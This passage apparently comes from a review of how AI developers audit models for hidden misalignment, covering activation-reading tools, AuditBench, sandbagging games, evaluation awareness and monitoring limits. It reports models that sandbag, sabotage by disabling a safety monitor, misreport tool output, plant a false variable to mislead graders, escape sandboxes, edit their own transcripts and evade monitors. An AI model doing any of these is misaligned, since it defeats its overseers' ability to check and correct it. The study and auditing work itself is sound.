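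On the team that did best, a single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of them responded to training documents about reward-model errors. But the researchers found the documents just as easily when they used the same sentence to search the training data for texts with a similar meaning. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so the tool's success was not good evidence that it had revealed what the model was hiding.

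The researchers got a more informative result from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Searching the data for similar texts only produced more recipes, but the sparse autoencoder's active entries included some about reward-model errors as well as cooking. Switching the reward-model entries on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This counterfactual test refutes the claim that the chocolate had nothing to do with reward models. The researchers used the autoencoder to choose what to switch off, much as a heat map drew attention to the source tag on the horse pictures.

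Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a real flaw may not have a small set of documents that explains it.

### Giving the task to AI agents

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer from earlier attempts. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and chooses which tools to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a version of the same model with different sets of tools. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

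Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without any training data, which the fourth human team had failed to do. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the autoencoder to the response. The autoencoder's output described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. The autoencoder also helped agents that had all the training data, but not those that had only the data from the first stage of training. Agents with only the first-stage data quickly found the documents by searching for "reward model", while agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, which didn't contain the documents.

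Sparse autoencoders didn't help in any of these conditions, although the human team had succeeded with one. The training data may explain the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on general text, and they note that in earlier work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included the documents about reward models.

A natural language autoencoder is made from copies of the model under study, so the copy that writes the text had learned about the same documents and might mention them even if the activation contained no trace of them. The text would still refute a developer's claim that the model had never learned about reward-model errors, because the autoencoder's own training data didn't include the documents and the copy's knowledge of them must have come from the model. But a mention of reward models next to the chocolate is only weak evidence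 that this knowledge affected the recipe, since the copy might have added it and the text also mentioned reward models in response to general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?"

An auditor could also have missed the objective by choosing the wrong layer. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer's activations often mentioned the model's individual habits but not reward models. The grading may also have slightly favoured the new tool, because the researchers extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

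### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool might work on one model by luck. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only praise. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess.

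An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 investigations in total. It ended each one with up to ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
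| Continuing an answer the agent has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

An earlier summary by Sheshadri and colleagues gives about 37% for chat alone. The three best tools all used a second language model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, these tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the audited model to continue raw text, it never did.

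The five tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

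Activation oracles had their most striking success with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle, but in only one run with chat alone. (The earlier summary gives zero.) The difference is too large to be luck, but the oracle wasn't necessary, because two of the prompting tools with a helper succeeded in 15 runs. The model was one of 12 the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the oracle might do worse on a new one.

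With the same model, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes to eight. Its labels mentioned AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked the model about AI policy until the model's bias became clear. These answers could refute a claim that the model was neutral about regulation, but the labels alone could not, since a neutral model can also represent the topic.

Agents often failed to use good evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder's labels for this model mentioned the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of looking for the cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The automated testing program's reports described this directly, but agents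 mistook it for sycophancy.

Some tools also produced false leads. When the researchers changed activations to make models more honest, the models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agents wasted time investigating. A developer could reasonably object if an auditor relied on such a confession.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure only sensitivity. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses the best tool, which finds 58% of them. Even if the tool never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower that chance only to about 10%. With the 22.2% average success rate across all tools on the hardest models, the chance would fall only to 16%.

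The success rates also don't measure how often an agent would accuse a sound model, because an agent can make up to nine wrong guesses and still succeed. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and succeed with 71% of the models without examining any of them. It would also make ten accusations against every sound model. To find out whether an accusation can refute a developer's assurance, researchers have to include in the audit some models for which the assurance is true.

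### Audits that include sound models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran such an audit with other organisations, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. Another team had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception.

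The auditors flagged all three sound models and one of the two that were sandbagging. Only 25% of the models they flagged were sandbagging, compared with 40% of all the models, so their accusations were misleading as evidence. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models to see whether their scores improved. They then identified the sandbagging model they had missed and cleared one of the sound models. But they also withdrew their one correct accusation and still suspected the other two sound models.

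The auditors raised a false alarm about one of the five models, a copy of a small comparison model that they knew to be sound. The copy had been padded with extra layers that made it look larger without changing what it did. The auditors put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%, mainly because they expected a model of that size to do better. Their actual estimate may have been lower, since the rules rewarded confident accusations.

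The deception probes did better than the auditors' other methods in the first phase. They gave consistently high scores only to the sandbagging model that the auditors missed. But they also responded to harmless habits, such as the double negatives that the preparing team had trained one of the sound models to overuse. Another sound model seemed suspicious only because the auditors had compared its scores with those for a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set.

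The auditors tested each probe by telling the model to underperform and checking whether the probe's score rose. It didn't rise on the other sandbagging model, so they rightly ignored that probe. They also didn't trust the probes enough to use them for the remaining models, although using them would have improved their predictions somewhat.

In an earlier practice round, the three sound models had no odd habits, and the auditors flagged none of them, compared with all three in the later round. An auditor who measures the false-alarm rate on ordinary models may greatly underestimate it for a model that is harmless but strange.

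An audit at Anthropic went much better. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two versions that weren't saboteurs. A testing program produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the results and classified all five correctly.

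The program's summaries and average scores clearly identified only one of the saboteurs. The program had usually described the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but averaging hid this evidence, partly because the sound models also misbehaved at times. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

This audit used no activation-reading tools. Its evidence was the models' own actions, which can refute a claim directly. For example, when one model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. This is enough to show, without a false-alarm rate, that the model sometimes disables safety monitors, although concluding that it meant to cause harm takes more evidence. One of the sound models also gave a false report when acting as a monitor, and the researcher put the chance that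 it was a saboteur below 50%.

Two sound models are too few to show that a method has a low false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 78% of sound models would still clear both about one time in twenty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that reads a model's activations, to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. As a control, they ran it on 50 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged two, which gives a rough false-alarm rate of 4%. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the rate may be much higher for conversations on that subject.

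### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation-reading tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They built an automated system, CHIVE, that first collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real chatbot conversations. A language model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. The agent repeats this for five to 15 edits, and another language model checks whether the results support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

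In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function "randomNum(max, min)", which picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than "max" and then adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The difference refutes the claim that the names had no effect on Gemma's answer.

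Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. Each question described a behaviour and an edit, and asked whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They used only edits with clear results, meaning those that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits that made little difference serve the same purpose as sound models in an audit. They are also a demanding control, because the investigating agent had selected each one as promising enough to try.

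A language model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It couldn't try the edit. The table shows how well three models did on 1,294 questions about Gemma, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
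|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also held when Karvonen and colleagues changed how many times Opus could use a tool, and when they had another AI agent search overnight for better instructions and settings.

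Opus did use what it learned from the tools, but the gains and losses cancelled out. With the natural language autoencoder, it correctly recognised 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, and correctly dismissed 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" therefore rose from 2.8 to 3.3. If an auditor initially thought there was a 20% chance that a feature affects the output, a "yes" from Opus would raise that to 45% instead of 41%. But the tool seems only to have made Opus more reluctant to say yes. Opus could have achieved much the same result without it by requiring stronger evidence from the conversation.

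### Why the tools didn't help

Like a reliance claim, each question in this test is about whether some feature of the prompt affects the output. The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, and the natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated the link in only three (0.6%). Checking every position in the conversation, instead of just those Opus had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%.

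Vaguer hints were more common. A language model that didn't know the results found at least one supporting hint in 47% of the cases where the edit mattered and 30% of those where it didn't. A hint alone has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so it raises a 20% probability that the edit mattered to 28%. But Opus could usually find the same information in the conversation, so adding the hints to its predictions improved its score by only 0.001.

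The autoencoder could also mislead Opus. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of another tool mentioned in the prompt. But "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's text referred to famous streamers. Opus therefore lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

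In another case, the autoencoder helped. Gemma had misinterpreted a piece of code that a user had pasted from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. Opus first attributed the mistake to the surrounding decompiler output and predicted that Gemma would probably not repeat it if given the piece of code alone. But the autoencoder's text repeated the misinterpretation at every point and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. Opus then correctly predicted that Gemma would repeat the mistake.

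### Planted flaws and natural behaviour

The same kinds of tool had helped in some audits of planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planting a flaw with narrow training leaves traces unrelated to the current conversation. For example, if a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so seeing it in the activations adds little. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training.

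The tools also serve different purposes in the audits and the prediction test. An AuditBench agent needs only a suspicion, which it can test by talking to the model. One useful hint among many irrelevant ones may be enough, especially with ten guesses. In CHIVE, the predictor already has the suspicion and must decide whether it is correct without testing it. An activation oracle could therefore be valuable in AuditBench without improving predictions in CHIVE.

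Even a tool used only to suggest hypotheses has to do better than guessing. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, chosen because they were trained before the cases were published and so couldn't have memorised the answers. They asked each model for five possible causes and repeated this ten times. For every case and both models, the tool's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that an auditor should ask a language model for possible causes before crediting a tool with finding one.

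There may be limits to how well anyone can predict the effect of an edit without trying it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on almost 37,000 questions about its own behaviour, after which it predicted that behaviour only about as well as Opus did from reading the conversation. A different model trained on the same kind of data about Qwen did equally well. A tool can't improve predictions much if most of what is predictable can already be predicted from the conversation.

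CHIVE also mainly covers simple behaviour, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these tools may more easily detect something more sophisticated, such as a plan to fool a grader, because a model may represent it more distinctly. They still consider the tools' failure on simple behaviour a discouraging sign. An auditor can settle the simple cases by editing the prompt, and needs the tools most when no clean edit is available.

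## How AI developers use these tools before releasing a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave better in a test than elsewhere. Editing the prompt can't cleanly remove this suspicion, because nobody knows exactly which parts of the prompt cause it. Anthropic looked for the suspicion with natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6, and used the same tool to investigate other puzzling behaviour in that model and in Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these investigations in enough detail to show which claims the tool helped to overturn and how much the conclusions relied on other evidence.

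### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the model under study. One copy, the target, stays unchanged, and the researchers train the other two by repeating four steps:

1. The target reads a passage, and the researchers record the activation *h* at one position in one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed instruction to describe a vector. The instruction contains a placeholder, and the researchers put *h* where the numbers for that placeholder would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
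3. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and computes a list of numbers, *ĥ*, from it.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that keep it small.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

- 1 − (average squared distance from *h* to *ĥ*) ÷ (average squared distance from *h* to the mean activation)

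A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they lost 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations when converting them to text and back.

An unprepared copy of the model writes nonsense in step 2 because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore trained the verbaliser on a simpler task first. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped, and the verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the target's activations. This preparation alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. However, the lists were guesses by a model that had seen the text but not the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that learning from them introduces unknown biases.

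After that, training rewards a description only for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. The name probably still helps by steering the reconstructor towards numbers typical of Korean history, which are roughly similar to those in the activation. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims, so training probably rewards some false claims.

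The two trained copies could also have developed a private code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. The researchers tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The scores dropped only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the words' ordinary meanings.

### How often the text is wrong

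To measure errors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each description and compare them with the passage the target model had read. They found false claims "at a substantial rate". For example, descriptions of a couplet about a carrot quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction kept improving, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is accurate.

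Anthropic's auditors trust a verbaliser's themes more than its details, because the themes held up better. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several of the last ten positions, because those claims were more likely to be true. However, repetition is weaker evidence than it may seem. Neighbouring activations carry much of the same information, and the same verbaliser describes all of them, so it can easily repeat a mistake at all ten positions.

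Both rules come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the passage. Auditors are usually more interested in claims about the model, such as "it thinks the user is lying". These can't be checked against the passage, and nobody knows how often they are wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that claims about internal reasoning could also be invented, and says that the company tries to corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

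Researchers can corroborate a description by editing it. In the carrot couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line suggested that Opus 4.6 already planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model's next line changed as they predicted. This refutes the claim that the model's state at the end of the first line had no influence on the rhyme. It is less clear that the model had a plan, because adding anything related to mice to an activation might make the word "mouse" more likely.

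A later experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions of the model's activations to say that even numbers earned a penalty instead. The resulting change to the activations produced more odd numbers than a random change did. The edited text didn't ask for odd numbers, so the edit can't have worked merely by promoting a word. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment on the public version of the model.

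### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and presented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the word caused the switch.

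When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This counterfactual test refuted the obvious explanation for that message, and it didn't need the autoencoder. The researchers also counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began. They rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbaliser wasn't just naming languages at random.

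The model seemed to be guessing the user's "real" language from very slight cues, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some foreign-language conversations in its training data into English and left the replies as they were. They searched the data and found such conversations.

The training data fit the hypothesis, but that doesn't prove they caused the switching. Anthropic's summary describes them as the cause, while the paper says only that they corroborated the hypothesis. Retraining the model without the faulty conversations would test this directly. It is also hard to say how much the autoencoder contributed, since an engineer who saw English prompts receiving Russian replies might well have searched the training data for the same pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue more narrowly in the autoencoder's favour that nobody would have thought to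 ask a question-answering tool whether the model took this user for a Russian speaker.

### A calculator that returned the wrong answer

During the same audit, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what its tools returned. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The transcript alone refutes the claim that the model faithfully reports what its tools return. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested why Opus reported 491 instead of the tool's 492: it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that answer. The researchers checked this explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly the entries of a sparse autoencoder influence a particular output. An entry for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the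 question, and it influenced the final answer more than the entry for the tool's 492 did. This counts against the idea that Opus simply misread the tool's output. But an attribution graph is itself an estimate, so it supports the explanation less strongly than a counterfactual test would. For instance, an auditor could set a sum too hard for the model to do without the tool and see whether it then repeats the tool's wrong answer.

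It is less certain whether Opus meant to deceive anyone. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the position where the model wrote the wrong report, so the researchers concluded that it was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to mislead. That conclusion relies on the descriptions not mentioning deception earlier, and nobody has measured how often the tool would miss a real plan. The attribution graph doesn't rule out a plan either, since a model could plan to hide a discrepancy and still get its number from its own arithmetic.

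The audit of Claude Mythos Preview raised a similar question about motive. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had used none. Anyone reading the script could see that this was false. According to the descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade the script and meant the variable to mislead them, though its written output contained no such reasoning. The experiment with odd and even numbers shows that such descriptions can track a real cause of behaviour, but it involved another model and a much simpler task.

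### Suspicion that the model didn't mention

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. It puts the model in an invented company, where the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The autoencoder's text for that run included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

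To find out how common this was, the researchers chose 50 random positions in each transcript and had a language model read the description for each one. They counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 referred to a test. The rates differed widely between tests and real use:

| Transcripts | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
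| Ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic | 4% |
| Conversations with claude.ai users who had agreed to share them | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never stated its suspicion that it was being tested. The readings showed suspicion at a rate above 5% in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. If the readings reflect the model's state, they refute a claim that many developers would like to make, that a model which doesn't mention a test doesn't suspect one.

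Nobody can observe what a model suspects, so the researchers checked this indirectly by changing things that ought to raise or lower suspicion. They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone puzzled by a lab result. The rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance. In six tests, they also changed the model's activations along the direction that separates a prompt announcing a test from a similar prompt without the announcement. Adding this direction raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

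These results fit the claim that the autoencoder detects the target's suspicion, but they could also arise because the verbaliser recognises tests itself. The verbaliser is a language model, and it may recognise a test from the subject matter in an activation even if the target did not. Realistic prompts would make this harder for the verbaliser too. Adding a "test" direction to the activations should likewise lead the verbaliser to write about tests, whether or not the target suspects one. Even a correct reading can be ambiguous. The researchers counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model can recognise the format of a programming problem without considering whether someone is judging its conduct.

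The percentages also depend on the rule that a transcript counts if a mention appears at any of the 50 positions read. If errors at different positions were independent, a 4% false-alarm rate per transcript would mean about 0.08% per position, and reading 500 positions instead of 50 would flag about a third of ordinary coding sessions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare sets of transcripts.

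The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, it found this suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because 50 positions cover little of a long response. But the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to a sentence in which the model wrote that it might be in a test.

### Passing a test for the wrong reason

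When a model declines to blackmail anyone, its developer may say this is because the model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals the developer intended. But if the model suspected it was being tested, it may have behaved well for that reason instead.

Suppose an aligned model passes the test 99% of the time, while a misaligned one passes 50% of the time if it suspects nothing and 99% of the time if it suspects a test. Suppose also that both kinds of model are equally likely to suspect a test. An auditor who starts with a 20% probability of misalignment can lower it to 11% after an unsuspecting pass, but must leave it at 20% after a suspicious one, because both kinds of model would probably have passed. A convincing reading of suspicion therefore raises the auditor's estimate from 11% back to 20%, but no higher. It doesn't show that the model would have blackmailed the engineer if it had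 thought the situation was real.

Researchers can get closer to answering that question by suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested and running the test again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being in a test, the rate rose to about 8%. This counterfactual test refutes the claim that the direction played no part in the 0% rate. However, the 8% rate comes from an altered model in a simulated setting. The subtraction removed only part of the awareness and may have changed other things, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower.

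The same doubt applies to an incident during a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of the evaluation. Both explanations predict the improved behaviour, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

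### Written reasoning as the main alternative

Most developers rely mainly on the reasoning a model writes while it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that this reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing has to write down some of the necessary work. Much like an unfaithful heat map, the text can reveal something that contradicts a developer's claim even if it is incomplete or inaccurate. The argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing. In AISI's tests, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take six minutes. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can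 make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to what went wrong.

Anthropic recently reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its published account of the model's testing, that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Similarly, OpenAI recently reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

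A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows both the value and the weakness of written evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later said that its monitor for written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have caught the early activity more than a day before the break-in. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had about 1,300 transcripts from agents that had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts. METR found successful edits, all of them small, in about 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and METR's 91-page report never mentions activations.

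### Outside reviews and Anthropic's own caution

Developers also use audit results to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) holds that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how these models were trained, and the findings of the alignment assessment. The assessment relies partly on audits that found nothing, and unreliable tools are worst at providing this kind of evidence. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

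In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reader can therefore accept the report's conclusion without accepting that the audits established it. METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In March, METR had judged the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

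AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

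AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, the developer hardly needs an autoencoder to learn that the model suspects a test. The developer still needs to find out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one, which a description of an activation can't show.

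Lindsey, who wrote the December update for Anthropic's interpretability team, argues that these trends make it more urgent to inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. More generally, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

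### What the published audits leave out

The autoencoder gave auditors useful leads in the cases of the Russian replies and the rigged calculator. The published accounts don't report how many other puzzling transcripts the auditors examined with it, or how often its output was useless or misled them. As with the published heat-map cases, the successes alone can't show how often the tool helps. This omission matters more because auditors must choose which passages to examine, and other passages might have led them to a different explanation. The tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript.

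False alarm rates are also missing, except for awareness of tests, where the ordinary coding sessions and claude.ai conversations give a rough rate. For the rigged calculator, the rate could be estimated by running the autoencoder on a hundred sums where the model honestly reports the tool's answer, and counting how often the descriptions mention deception.

These tools have also rarely been compared with simply reading the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoders on five tasks, such as inferring facts about a user, and concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all of them. An auditor who wants to know whether a model suspected a test could also ask it afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the autoencoder: the model might answer dishonestly, or might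 notice clues when asked that it had missed at the time. These are good reasons, but it would take an experiment to show how much difference they make.

Anthropic has one such comparison, from the model trained to please its graders. Without access to the training data, agents found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it. The gain is clear, but agents with the autoencoder still missed the objective so often that finding nothing gives little reassurance. The CHIVE experiments found no gain over reading the conversation for behaviour that nobody had planted. The Opus 4.6 cases also involve behaviour that nobody deliberately planted. Anthropic could test how much the autoencoder helps in such cases by giving the same transcripts to two groups of auditors, only one of which has the tool.

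## What standard of evidence an alignment audit should apply

Published audits rarely state how often a tool raises false alarms, or what the auditors would have concluded from the transcript alone. Several groups have proposed rules that would fill these gaps, but most wrote for researchers, who want to know whether a finding is real. An auditor also has to decide whether to investigate further, delay a release or vouch for a model, and these decisions need different amounts of evidence.

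### Rules proposed for researchers

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) ask researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. Their first example is a poor hypothesis, that neurons which respond mainly to one feature are the "foundation" of a network. No experiment can refute this, because nobody can say what it would mean for these neurons not to be the foundation. The hypothesis that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they might exist without mattering. A better hypothesis is that removing them will lower the network's accuracy.

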